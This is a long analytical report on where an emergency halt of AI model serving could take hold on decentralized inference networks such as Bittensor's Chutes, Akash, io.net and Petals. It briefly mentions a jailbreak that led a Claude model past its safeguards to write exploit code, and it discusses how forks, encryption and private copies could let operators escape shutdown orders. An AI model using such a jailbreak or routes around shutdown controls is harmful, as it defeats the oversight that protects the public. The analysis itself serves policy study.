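# Where a shutdown could take hold on decentralized AI inference networks

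## How token-paid AI networks serve a model

In a decentralized AI inference network, many unrelated people supply the computers that run AI models for strangers. Bittensor, Akash and io.net pay these suppliers in cryptocurrency, while Petals, an academic project, relies on volunteers. On all four, most of the machines belong to someone other than the organisation that wrote the software.

That arrangement complicates an emergency halt, which is an order to stop serving one or more AI models quickly and everywhere. A conventional provider such as OpenAI can switch off its own servers, but on a decentralized network several parties each control a piece of the service. Each piece is a possible lever, meaning a person, company or component that somebody can force to stop part of the network.

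### Basic terms

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce answers. Training, an earlier and much more expensive stage, sets the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers. During inference, a computer holds those numbers in memory and calculates the answer one fragment at a time, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Engineers call the fragments tokens, and a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Units of cryptocurrency are also called tokens, so below, "text tokens" means the fragments and "tokens" alone means the currency.

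These networks depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a stranger's machine can only run a model if it holds a copy. Many are available, and in early November 2026 Chutes, a company that sells inference on Bittensor, added seven to its catalogue, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code from Moonshot AI. Prices for the seven start at $0.30 per million input text tokens.

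A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend in batches called blocks. Chain validators are the computers that produce or finalize those blocks. Tokens are balances on the ledger that their owners can send to one another without a bank. Staking tokens means locking them up in return for voting weight or a share of rewards. Emissions are newly created tokens that the ledger's software pays to participants, as Bitcoin does for the people who keep its ledger running. A network with emissions can therefore pay its suppliers before it has any customers.

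Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to apply Bitcoin's mechanics to AI (Weiss, 2025, *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*). Its token, TAO, is capped at 21 million. The network consists of subnets, separate markets that each pay for one kind of AI work, such as text generation or protein folding. Several subnets sell inference, the largest being Chutes, subnet 64.

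### One request

A developer who wants to use a DeepSeek model through Chutes opens an account, buys credit and receives a secret key. The developer's program then sends each prompt, together with the key, to a web address that Chutes runs. The server at that address, called the gateway, passes customers' requests to node operators, who run the machines that serve the model. Bittensor calls its node operators miners, although their work is unlike Bitcoin mining.

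Chutes's software picks a miner that has the model loaded, the miner's GPUs calculate the answer, and the gateway returns the text to the developer. Chutes regards its miners as anonymous, so it does not assume they are honest. It asks for attestation, a signed proof from a chip that the chip is genuine and runs approved software.

The developer may never deal with Chutes directly. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers through one account, resells Chutes's capacity. SayGM, a gateway on Bittensor's subnet 28 that offers closed models such as Claude and GPT alongside open-weight ones, has also resold it since October 2026. A request sent through either service passes through two gateways before it reaches a GPU.

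The blockchain plays no part in answering a prompt. Bittensor's chain records staking, rewards and performance scores and holds the token balances, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). The prompt and the answer never reach the chain, and the developer does not wait for a block.

### One payment

The developer pays Chutes, while the miner's income comes mainly from a separate source, emissions. The *Emissions* page of Bittensor's technical documentation gives the numbers.

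The chain adds a block every 12 seconds and creates 0.5 TAO with each one, or about 3,600 TAO a day. Until mid-December 2025 the rate was double that. The chain divides the new TAO among the subnets, mainly by the market price of each subnet's own token, known generically as alpha. Most of the TAO enters a pool of TAO and alpha, where anyone can swap one for the other at a price set by the pool's contents. Miners receive none of the TAO at this stage.

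The chain also creates up to one unit of alpha per block for the people who work on the subnet. Subnet validators are Bittensor participants who score the miners' work and so decide their pay. Despite the name, the role does not involve producing blocks. By default, every 360 blocks (about 72 minutes), the chain combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake, and pays out the accumulated alpha. Unless the subnet's owner has changed the split, 18% goes to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the subnet validators and the people who have staked tokens behind them.

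In August 2026, for example, participants in Targon (subnet 4) shared 360 alpha per round, of which miners received 147.6. At the time, each alpha was priced at 0.0566 TAO, so the miners' share was worth about 8.4 TAO, or about $2,900 at TAO's March 2026 price of about $345. That is the total per round for all of Targon's miners, before their own selling lowers the price. The alpha and TAO prices both change constantly, so a miner's income in dollars can halve even if the work stays the same.

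To pay for electricity or rented hardware, the miner swaps alpha for TAO in the pool, sends the TAO to a cryptocurrency exchange and sells it there for dollars. TAO trades on the major exchanges (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). Every ledger entry, from the scores to the swap, depends on the chain validators. On Bittensor these are an approved group, and running a computer or holding TAO is not enough to join it (Bittensor, *Chain consensus*).

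So a customer's request depends on the gateway and the miner, while the miner's next payment depends on the subnet validators, the chain validators and the exchange. If an order stopped the validators and the exchange, miners would keep answering requests until they decided that unpaid work was not worth the electricity.

Chutes's reported figures give a rough idea of how much its miners depend on emissions. *Full Recap of Chutes' NS*, in The TAO Daily, a trade publication that covers Bittensor, summarizes a presentation in which the Chutes team put its revenue at $9,000 to $20,000 a day. Learn Bittensor's *Chutes* lists the subnet's share of emissions at 14.77%. At the present rate of 3,600 TAO a day, that would be about 530 TAO, or some $145,000 at the December 2025 price of $272. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because neither is clearly dated and the TAO goes into the pool,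 where it supports the price at which miners sell, rather than into their wallets. The share also changes, and The TAO Daily reported in March 2026 that it had dropped to its lowest level since February 2025. Still, it is not disputed that miners receive more than customers pay, and The TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* describes closing that gap as the company's current aim.

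The rule that divides TAO among subnets has changed three times since early 2025. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators voted on the shares. Market prices then determined the shares until November 2025, when net inflows of stake replaced them. The current rule uses prices again and penalizes subnets that hold back miners' pay. Anyone planning to stop a subnet by cutting off its income would need to check which rule is in force at the time.

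### The other three networks

Akash rents out servers, and the customer decides what runs on them. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* describes the process. The customer, or tenant, writes a short file that specifies the software to run and the price offered. Providers, as Akash calls its node operators, bid for the job in a reverse auction, where sellers compete by lowering their prices. The tenant picks a bid, the blockchain records a lease, and the provider's machine starts the tenant's software in an isolated container.

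Someone who wants to serve a model on Akash therefore rents a machine, downloads the model and runs it. The auction does not require the provider to know that the job is inference or which model it involves. Anyone enforcing an order to stop one named model would first have to find the leases that serve it. Customers who do not want to rent a server can use AkashML, a managed inference service that Akash's *Q4 2025 Report* lists among that quarter's launches. AkashML has an ordinary gateway, which an order could name.

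Since 2026, Akash tenants have paid prices in dollars. The software uses the money to buy Akash's own token, AKT, on the market, destroys those tokens, and pays the provider in ACT, a newly created credit with a stable value. Akash providers therefore carry less currency risk than Bittensor's miners.

io.net is closer to an ordinary company. It gathers processors from data centres and individual owners into one pool, sells time on them through its own website, and settles on Solana, a large general-purpose blockchain that io.net does not control. Petals has no ledger at all. Volunteers install a program and each of them holds part of a large model, and a user's own software passes the calculation from one volunteer to the next.

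| Layer | Bittensor (Chutes) | Akash | io.net | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's way in | Chutes's gateway, or a reseller such as OpenRouter | Direct rental, or AkashML's gateway | Company's website and programming interface | Free software on the user's own computer |
| Match between job and machine | Chutes's software | Reverse auction; tenant picks the bid | Company's software | User's software finds volunteers |
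| Machines | Miners | Providers | Data centres and individual owners | Volunteers |
| Who judges the work | Subnet validators | The tenant | The company | Nobody in particular |
| Ledger | Own chain, approved chain validators | Own chain, about 100 chain validators | Solana | None |
| What operators receive | Subnet tokens, convertible to TAO | ACT credits | Payment on Solana, partly in the IO token | Nothing |
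| Organisations behind it | Opentensor Foundation; Chutes Global Corp | Overclock Labs; Decentralized Cloud Foundation | io.net | BigScience research collaboration |

The io.net column describes the design the company used when it launched its IO token in 2024, and the Petals column describes the software its developers first released in 2022.

The Akash column may become outdated, because Akash plans to give up its own blockchain. Akash (2026) said on 2 November that it would move its infrastructure to Solana over the next 24 months, after token holders voted 97.3% in favour on a 69.4% turnout. That vote covered only the token, according to *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026). Holders can swap AKT one for one for a Solana version, through a one-way portal that stays open for two years. Moving the marketplace itself, the auctions and leases, needs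 a second proposal, and no timeline exists for it. The plan also requires a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal.

A later Akash blog headline, "November at Akash: AKT on Solana", suggests that the token has moved to Solana. The marketplace still runs on the old chain, which has roughly 100 validators. If the marketplace moves too, those validators will lose their role, and anyone who wanted to halt Akash's ledger would have to deal with Solana's much larger group. The motive appears to be lower costs more than resilience. Akash expects Solana fees for the whole marketplace to total 0.075 SOL a day, about $7 at early November prices.

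### How large the networks are

Token value is the easiest thing to measure but the least informative about inference. Maymin, who discloses co-owning a project on Bittensor, puts the market value of all TAO at $3.4 billion in March 2026, up from the $2.7 billion that Weiss reported in December 2025. The subnets' own tokens were worth about another $1.4 billion. AKT traded at $0.61 on 3 November 2026.

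Operators are harder to count. Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, found 106,839 miner wallets on Bittensor. That number includes every wallet that appeared as a miner between March 2023 and February 2025, and one person can own many wallets. The maximum number of registrations is more useful. Each subnet admits at most 256 participants, including validators, and 128 subnets were active in March 2026, so the whole network had room for 32,768 registrations. In May the Opentensor Foundation, which develops the core software, doubled the number of available subnets to 256, according to xTAO (2026), a listed company that runs a Bittensor validator. Most of those places have nothing to do with serving language models. Chutes, like any subnet, has at most 256 participants, though one miner may run many GPUs.

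Less evidence is available for Akash. Own Your Mind, a site that scores decentralized projects, judged its number of providers small for a cloud marketplace and noted that it fell during 2025. Akash's own *2025 Year in Review*, by Javed, reports 3.1 million deployments, about 60% of GPU capacity in use, and a single-day record of just over $13,000 in fees. These figures cover all paid computing on Akash, including inference. Its best day in 2025 was within the range that Chutes claims for a normal day.

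Published figures disagree most about usage of Chutes. Jon Durbin of Chutes cites roughly 160 billion text tokens served in a single day. An Own Your Mind article compares that total with the daily counts OpenRouter publishes for each of its suppliers. Chutes's traffic on OpenRouter peaked at about 42 billion text tokens on 7 February 2026, fell to between 8 and 12 billion by late March, and was 6.8 billion at the latest reading, less than a twentieth of Durbin's figure. OpenRouter is only one of Chutes's sales channels, and its counts exclude customers who use Chutes's own gateway. Outsiders can therefore verify only a small part of Durbin's figure, but the comparison doesn't show that it is false.

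Chutes (2026) reported in July that it earned $282,000 per trillion text tokens on a 90-day average. As a rough check, dividing the daily revenue of $9,000 to $20,000 by that rate gives 32 to 71 billion text tokens a day. The rate had been rising, so if the revenue figures are from before July, the volume was probably higher.

The other check uses a decline that Chutes reported in March 2026, when it said that it had processed 45% fewer text tokens over six weeks. Chutes' *From Volume to Value* lists what the company had cut: a sponsored free tier (about 20 billion text tokens a day), a free daily quota (10 billion), and a privately hosted model (10 billion) that cost nine times what it earned. If those 40 billion made up the whole 45%, Chutes was serving about 90 billion a day before the cuts and about 50 billion after. The company also mentions "billions more" in abuse of its subscriptions,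 and including those would raise both estimates.

Both checks rely on Chutes's own statements, and they give similar daily totals, well below 160 billion and well above what OpenRouter records. A reasonable estimate for the spring of 2026 is around 50 billion text tokens a day, with a wide margin on either side. ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, credits Chutes with 91 trillion text tokens and more than 400,000 active users, but that token total does not fit the estimate. Chutes opened in December 2024, so even if the total ran up to November 2026, it would require an average above 130 billion a day since then. Such an average is hard to reconcile with a decline of 45%, or with the use of a single 160-billion-token day as proof of scale.

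No current count for io.net or Petals is even this reliable. io.net reports its own processor totals, and a processor that has connected may not be working for a paying customer. Petals has no paying customers or token, so its size at any time is the number of volunteers online.

### Open entry and the three measures

For the purposes of a shutdown, these networks differ from an ordinary cloud company because entry is permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical rules can join as a node operator without approval. How open they are varies. Chutes describes its miners as "anonymous and permissionless", but a newcomer must still get one of the subnet's limited places and have hardware that passes attestation. Anyone with suitable hardware can become an Akash provider, although Akash has also planned to put its own machines in commercial data centres under vetted operators. On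 Petals, a volunteer only has to install the software. io.net's pool is also open to outside owners, but the company controls entry and could close it.

Because of permissionless entry, it is not enough to ask whether an order can switch something off. Three measures apply to every lever.

Speed is the time between the order arriving and the machines no longer answering requests. A company can shut down a gateway it owns within minutes. A lever that works through pay takes at least until the next payout, and then until operators lose patience and stop serving the model.

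Reach is the share of the network's inference that the lever stops. For Chutes, estimates of reach depend on its total volume, which is disputed. If OpenRouter alone dropped Chutes, and traffic there was 6.8 billion text tokens a day, the reach would be about 4% on the company's figure of 160 billion and about 14% on the working figure of 50 billion. Reach within one network also leaves out other places that serve the same open-weight model, including ordinary cloud companies and private machines.

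Durability is how long the effect lasts. New operators may join, customers may find another way in, and developers may produce a fork, a copy of the network's software or ledger that restarts under other people's control. Permissionless entry affects this measure most directly, because an authority's seizure of a hundred machines has no lasting effect if a hundred others register the following week.

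The measures combine by multiplication. Suppose a network serves 50 billion text tokens a day, and a lever takes two days to act, then stops 80% of the traffic for ten days until replacements arrive. The network serves 100 billion tokens before the lever takes hold. Over the next ten days, the lever prevents 0.8 × 50 billion × 10, or 400 billion tokens, while the network still serves another 100 billion. If the order is meant to stop a model that helps people build weapons, the first two days may matter more than the following ten. If it is meant to keep the model out of use until somebody repairs it, a lever that fails after ten days allows ten days for the repair.

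## Three views on whether these networks can be shut down

People who study, build or invest in these networks disagree about how quickly an emergency halt would work, how much it would stop and how long it would last. Supporters of the networks expect it to stop almost nothing, while critics expect it to stop nearly everything because a few people already hold the controls. A more moderate view is that it would reduce the volume of inference for a while, and then much of the traffic would return.

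The argument reached a wider public in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models. Anthropic is a conventional company, but supporters of decentralized AI took the episode as proof of their case.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

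Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It came as a private letter from the Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to get US permission before giving any of them access, Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody that evening. Its other models stayed available.

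Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code exploiting one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same code, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Chutes has since added Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government disagreed with it about how serious the jailbreak was. If Anthropic was right, the order stopped two products but left the worrying ability available elsewhere.

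On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners.

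The order was very effective by the three measures. It took hold within hours, reached all customer use of both models, and lasted nearly 19 days for Fable 5, until the government chose to end it. It could do this because the models are closed. Customers never receive the parameters, so they depend on Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models.

Traders responded by buying tokens connected with decentralized AI. TAO rose by as much as 30% within 12 hours and by about 39% over the following days, peaking near $283, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. By 18 June, with both models still off, it had fallen to about $236, up 11% on the week. Akash's AKT gained 18% that week, while bitcoin lost 0.8%.

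These price rises are weak evidence about shutdowns. Even at its peak, TAO traded below its March price of about $345. Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the NEAR blockchain, attributed his own token's rise to changes in its supply and fees rather than to the AI debate. Most importantly, prices reflect what traders expect and can rise without anyone sending a prompt to a miner. Usage would be a better test. A jump in OpenRouter's daily counts for Chutes between 12 June and 1 July would suggest that some of Anthropic's customers had moved there.

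### The case that nobody can switch them off

Zach Pandl, head of research at the asset manager Grayscale, which sells cryptocurrency funds, wrote to clients on the Monday after the order that the episode "drives home the need for decentralized alternatives", according to Cointelegraph's *Anthropic shutdown makes a strong case for decentralized AI* (2026). He reasoned that when a handful of companies in the United States and China control the best models, one directive or lawsuit can remove access for the whole world. A year earlier, Moore and Pandl's *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Crypto Sector* had presented blockchains as a possible answer to centralized control of AI.

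Erik Voorhees, founder of the privacy-focused AI app Venice, was briefer: "There's a reason we built Venice." Polosukhin and Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, explained the reasoning at greater length in interviews with The Defiant.

Their case starts with the models. The June order worked because it went to the one company that could withdraw Fable 5, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Brukhman pointed out that open-weight models from Chinese laboratories score within a few percentage points of the best closed models on public tests. He expects people to keep wanting them "whether the State Department likes that or not".

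Bittensor's operators can mine or build a subnet without identifying themselves. An authority that wanted to repeat the June order would have to find the miners, who may live in countries where its orders have no force, and then find anyone who replaces them.

Polosukhin's design also removes the intermediary company. He wants inference to run on a permissionless network, with encryption from the user to the machine that computes the answer. The computation would run in secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware can also prove that the right program ran, with a performance loss he estimates at a few percent. Operators could not see users' questions, so they could not refuse some of them on a government's behalf.

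Pluralis, a startup that CoinFund backs, goes further by splitting a model's parameters among the participants so that none holds the full set. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, explained to its clients that no single participant could then alter or withdraw the model.

Some supporters also point to the networks' scale. In 2024 Steeves described Bittensor as a supercomputer bigger than any government or corporation could build centrally. The argument comes from Bitcoin, whose computing power Bittensor describes in an essay on its website as "out of reach for any government". The comparison does not transfer well, because Bitcoin's computing power protects its ledger by forcing an attacker to outspend it. Someone could halt inference without having more GPUs than the network, by finding a way to make the network stop using its own.

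Most of these speakers sell or hold what they recommend. Grayscale has applied to turn its Bittensor trust into an exchange-traded fund, and late in 2025 it raised TAO to about 43% of its AI fund, according to MetaTrader's *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*. Barry Silbert, who launched Grayscale, is a keen promoter of Bittensor, according to Fortune (2025). A later Fortune article reported that Digital Currency Group, the conglomerate he founded, held around $100 million of TAO in 2024, and that he has since started Yuma, a company devoted to Bittensor. Venice and NEAR have tokens worth about $0.7 billion and $2.9 billion. Galaxy discloses that it may hold the assets it writes about. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the endorsements add little to the reasoning behind them.

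The June order shows that a government can cut off a closed model quickly, but it is not evidence that a government would fail against Bittensor, because the order did not apply to Bittensor. Some of the examples also do not fit the claim. Venice is an app with a known founder, who could receive a letter just as Anthropic did. Chutes runs its own gateway. Polosukhin was describing how inference ought to run, but most customers today reach these networks through a company.

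Two investors in the field doubt that the networks could replace much. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the crypto data firm Sentora, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralized models and the leading ones has widened. Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly expects crypto to help people run existing open-weight models privately and cheaply, rather than to produce rivals to Mythos. He also doubts that an AI without an off switch is always desirable, saying, "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos."

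### The case that a few people already control them

Critics question whether AI tokens deliver decentralization or only the appearance of it. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, reviewed ten of these tokens, including TAO. Nine of the projects do their AI work wholly or mainly off the blockchain. Only Cortex, a little-used network, runs models on the chain. Mafrur concluded that the blockchain's guarantees cover the token payments, while the AI service remains opaque and users must trust whoever provides it.

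Anyone who controls the AI service can therefore interrupt it while the ledger keeps running. But Mafrur mainly wanted to know whether these tokens offer anything that ordinary AI companies don't, and he did not test who could shut a network down. He also counts resistance to censorship among the real benefits of a blockchain.

The stronger evidence concerns Bittensor's administration. The Triumvirate, a group of three Opentensor Foundation keys, controls the sudo key, which can change or pause the blockchain. Token holders have no on-chain vote because the developers removed the code for an earlier senate of large validators, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. The Rao Foundation, which develops the core protocol, runs the computers that produce the blocks, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, and the holders of the sudo key can change who produces blocks.

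Some builders have left over this. BSCN (2026) reported that Sam Dare, who took his company Covenant AI off Bittensor in April 2026, called the arrangement "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate. On the same day, a new site, Tao Papers, claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controls. Steeves disputed the allegations and said his actions were ordinary participation, visible to everyone on the chain. Even if the count is right, it shows who usually installs upgrades, not whether the other keyholders could refuse one.

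The critics' case is stronger for io.net, where one company controls entry, than for Akash, where tenants choose their own providers, and it hardly applies to Petals. On Bittensor, the people with the sudo key could cut off miners' income at once, but miners could keep answering prompts without pay.

### Steeves's defence: centralized for now

Steeves accepts much of the criticism. He resigned as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026 but said that daily development would continue as before. In an essay that June, he conceded that Bittensor is not decentralized in the way Bitcoin is, and that he still sets its core direction with a small group of trusted engineers. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* ("Const" is Steeves's online name), he argued that AI changes too fast for decisions by vote, and that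 a network that gives up central direction too early is stuck with a mediocre design.

He also pointed to the ways Bittensor is already open. It set no tokens aside for insiders before launch, anyone may take part, and 128 subnet teams and more than 20 main validator teams run its daily work. He thinks these features could not be added later, whereas he can hand over control of the core software at any time.

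He cites the precedent of Bitcoin, which its pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, directed for about two and a half years. Bittensor is late by that standard, since it had already been running for five years when he wrote, and his target of about 18 months puts the handover around December 2027. BSCN gives a different version of the comparison, in which Bitcoin needed to be decentralized from the start to resist financial control, but Bittensor can wait because AI has not yet faced such pressure. If that is his reasoning, the Fable 5 order weakened it in the same month, since Anthropic had no warning of the letter.

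Steeves lists five things to finish before the handover: stronger competition among validators on the root network (Bittensor's top-level network, where holders stake TAO), borrowing from both sides of the subnets' trading pools, more power for people who commit their alpha for long periods, further adjustment of the emissions formula, and the removal of teams that take money out without contributing. These mostly concern the network's economics. None takes the sudo key from its holders, so a shutdown method that relies on the key would remain fully effective until the end of the plan.

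Bittensor's developers have also designed a new system for governing the chain, set out in Bittensor's *Governance Plan*. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change, and the Triumvirate has seven days to vote on it. Two of its three votes are enough to pass it on. A panel of up to 32 people, half leading subnet owners and half holders with large stakes, can then review the change during a delay of one to two days. A vote of 51% against cancels the change, and 75% in favour puts it into effect at the next block. If the panel does neither, the change takes effect when the delay ends.

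To force a halt through, an authority would need one proposer and two Triumvirate members to comply, and then fewer than 17 objections from a full panel of 32 reviewers. Passing it without the delay would take 24 votes in favour. The system would therefore slow a halt by at least a day and let the reviewers refuse it, but three willing or frightened people could still start one, and it would go ahead if the reviewers did nothing. The panel can't block a halt until it has members.

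In May 2026 Steeves said the new system would arrive during the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The documentation of 3 August still listed it as unfinished, with the sudo key in use. A separate change, which would let holders of staked TAO choose the chain validators, has a target of roughly a year. Steeves says the keys will be thrown away as the final step, leaving rules that no group can alter.

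If he keeps to the date, any lever that depends on the keyholders would expire around the end of 2027. However, an authority that reached them earlier could order them to keep the key or postpone the handover. Other plans could add new levers. TAO Daily's *Is Bittensor Actually Decentralized?* reports that Bittensor's supporters have discussed letting the Triumvirate dissolve subnets in extreme cases. Steeves has also suggested that the new voting system could first be used to stop emissions to exploitative subnets, among other things, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. Both powers are meant for fraud, but a government could ask for their use against a subnet that serves a dangerous model.

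### The case for a temporary effect

The view that levers would work for a time without ending the activity has support from both camps. Galaxy is optimistic about crypto and AI, yet it told clients that the simplest protection against another June order is open weights, which "require no crypto at all". If an order closed Chutes completely, some of its customers would run a model such as DeepSeek or GLM on their own machines or change supplier.

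Galaxy also warned that regulators could target the networks for helping people build and run AI models without supervision. MetaTrader's article points out that exchanges and the people who run validators are all based in places with laws. On this view, authorities can act against the networks because the networks rely on people and companies that can be found. Such action would be only partly effective, because the models, the software and the demand would remain whatever happened to those people.

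In discussing governance, Mafrur notes that a company can comply with a legal demand through its lawyers and internal rules, while a network without a formal organisation has more difficulty responding. He suggests that legal uncertainty could split such networks into forks with different levels of control. An order might then leave one network that complies and another that doesn't. The total volume would depend on how many miners and customers chose each, and the share of customers who would choose the non-compliant network is uncertain.

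The hardware that large models need also limits who can replace a departed operator. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A home computer cannot hold it, but a single server with eight such GPUs can. An authority could in principle trace the purchase or rental of such servers. But eight GPUs are a tiny installation by the standards of AI companies, and a rule aimed at large computing centres would not cover them.

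Checks on AI companies don't solve this either. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, which Galaxy describes, developers may voluntarily give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. This check happens before release, so once a developer has published a model's parameters, the check has no effect on copies that strangers already run.

A shutdown measure can be worth using even if its effect is temporary. Suppose one cuts a network's traffic by 80% for ten days, by 40% for the next ten, by 20% for the ten after that, and keeps halving in this way as customers and operators return. In total, it prevents 16 days' worth of normal traffic, or 800 billion text tokens on a network that serves 50 billion a day. Keeping the cut at 80% would require repeating the measure every ten days, and even that would work only if people did not get better at evading it.

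Both camps can object to these numbers. Supporters would say volume is the wrong measure, because the users an authority worries about most have the strongest reason to keep a private copy and would be the first to return. Critics would say the traffic might never return, because a replacement network would need its own gateway, customers and a token somebody wants to buy, and miners with expensive GPUs could earn money elsewhere in the meantime. Only evidence about how fast real networks recover can show which objection is closer to the truth.

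### Questions that evidence could answer

For each lever, supporters of the networks predict that daily volume will barely move, while critics predict that it will collapse and stay low for as long as the people in control comply. A third group predicts a sharp drop, followed by recovery over days or weeks. These predictions can be checked against records of past outages, seizures and delistings, and against the rules written into the software.

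| Lever | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways and websites | If Chutes's gateway closed, what share of its customers' prompts would the same miners still be answering after one day, and after thirty? | Traffic during past outages; the existence of another working way in |
| Blockchain | If Bittensor's chain stopped, for how long would miners go on answering prompts, and could anyone restart the ledger without the present keyholders? | Service levels during earlier halts, such as Bittensor's in July 2024 |
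| Subnet validators | How few validators would have to stop rewarding a model's miners to end their pay, and could others restore it? | The distribution of stake; the scoring rules |
| Core developers and foundations | Could the sudo keyholders stop one subnet under an order, and would most miners and validators follow a fork that ignored it? | Past uses of the key; the fate of earlier forks |
| Token listings | When exchanges drop a token, how far does operators' income in dollars fall, and how many leave within a month? | Prices and operator numbers before and after delistings |
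| Node operators | After a network suddenly loses many operators, how many days does it need to regain its former volume on the same model? | Registration records; recovery after seizures or bans |

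## Closing the gateways and websites that customers use

Chutes's customers reach its miners through servers that one company, Chutes Global Corp, operates. If the company obeyed an order to switch them off, customers' requests would stop reaching the miners, even if nobody interfered with the blockchain or found a miner. How long the halt lasted would depend on whether customers could reach the same miners another way.

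### A prompt's route through Chutes

Customers' programs send prompts to Chutes at one web address, and a second address handles accounts, billing and customers' keys. Chutes lists both in a machine-readable service description, and they share a domain name with the company's public website. Customers can pay by credit card or in cryptocurrency. According to the guide published with Chutes's command-line tools, developers who use the tools register with a Bittensor wallet and then create keys.

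The prompt goes to a group of programs that choose a miner's machine, relay the prompt and check the miners. Chutes calls this group its central validator and API server, but "validator" has a narrower meaning on Bittensor, so "central servers" is clearer here.

The central servers encrypt the prompt, sign the call and send it to the miner's machine, where a program called SGLang runs the model. Chutes sets SGLang to require a password and accept connections only from inside the same machine. Chutes's own software passes calls to SGLang only if the central servers have signed them. The answer returns by the same route. A customer who learned a miner's address would therefore get no answer from the machine, and the miner could not use this installation to sell answers to anyone else.

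Chutes also offers a more private route, which *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Agar, March 2026) describes. The customer's software requests a list of up to five suitable machines from the central servers, each with ten single-use codes that expire after 75 seconds. It encrypts the prompt so that only the chosen machine can read it, then sends it to the central servers with one of the codes. The servers check and delete the code, then forward the encrypted prompt. They cannot read the question or the answer, but they can identify the customer, the application the request is for and the number of text tokens to bill.

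Polosukhin argues that encryption prevents selective refusals. This holds for miners on Chutes's private route, though Chutes's *Private AI Inference* acknowledges that the route does not carry all of the company's traffic. Chutes itself can still refuse requests without reading them by turning away a customer, withdrawing a model or stopping all forwarding.

### What would stop if Chutes complied

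If Chutes switched off its central servers, new requests would fail almost at once. The private route would fail too, because even customers with unexpired codes would have to send their prompts through those servers.

Closing Chutes's servers would also cut off customers who reach Chutes through resellers such as OpenRouter and SayGM, because those resellers depend on the same servers. Lava, another reseller, forwards its Chutes requests to the same inference address. Closing a single reseller would cut off only that reseller's customers.

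The miners' machines also depend on the company to start up. Since June 2026 every model on Chutes has run on machines that must pass attestation, according to Agar's *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*. Each machine's main disk is encrypted, and Chutes's servers release the passphrase only after the machine passes the check, Agar explains in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*. The machine then runs only software packages that Chutes has signed, and each new copy of a model needs a launch permit from the central servers. If the servers stayed off, a miner who restarted a machine could not bring it back into service.

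An order might apply to one model instead of the whole service. Chutes is well placed to carry out such an order, because its software records the exact version of the model behind each answer and can run random checks on the model files on a miner's disk. Removing a model from the public catalogue would probably take minutes.

Finding every copy of the banned model would take longer than deleting its catalogue entry, because customers can also deploy their own applications on Chutes. An application can download a model's parameters when it starts, so a customer could load the banned model under another name. Chutes says that since July, partner subnets have been able to keep their models and code private from other users. The company could still search the software packages, because it builds them all itself.

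An authority would also need someone to give the order to. Agar, in *Who are the founders of Chutes AI?* (November 2025), names Chutes Global Corp, says it has no chief executive, and lists eleven core contributors, most by online names. This might delay the order, but it would not protect the service, since somebody must hold the accounts the servers run on.

If the contributors ignored an order, the authority could turn to their suppliers. The central servers use AlloyDB, a Google database service, and rely on an outside company, Depot, to build software. The servers would probably survive losing a supplier, but with some interruption. In 2026 Chutes left its hosting provider after a steep price increase and rebuilt much of the system elsewhere.

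A shutdown could also target the domain name, since whoever controls the registry could redirect the website, the inference address and the account address together. If Chutes resisted, it could register a new name and customers would have to change one setting in their programs, so the disruption might last a few days. An order that Chutes obeyed would remain effective for as long as it complied.

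### Whether miners could carry on without the company

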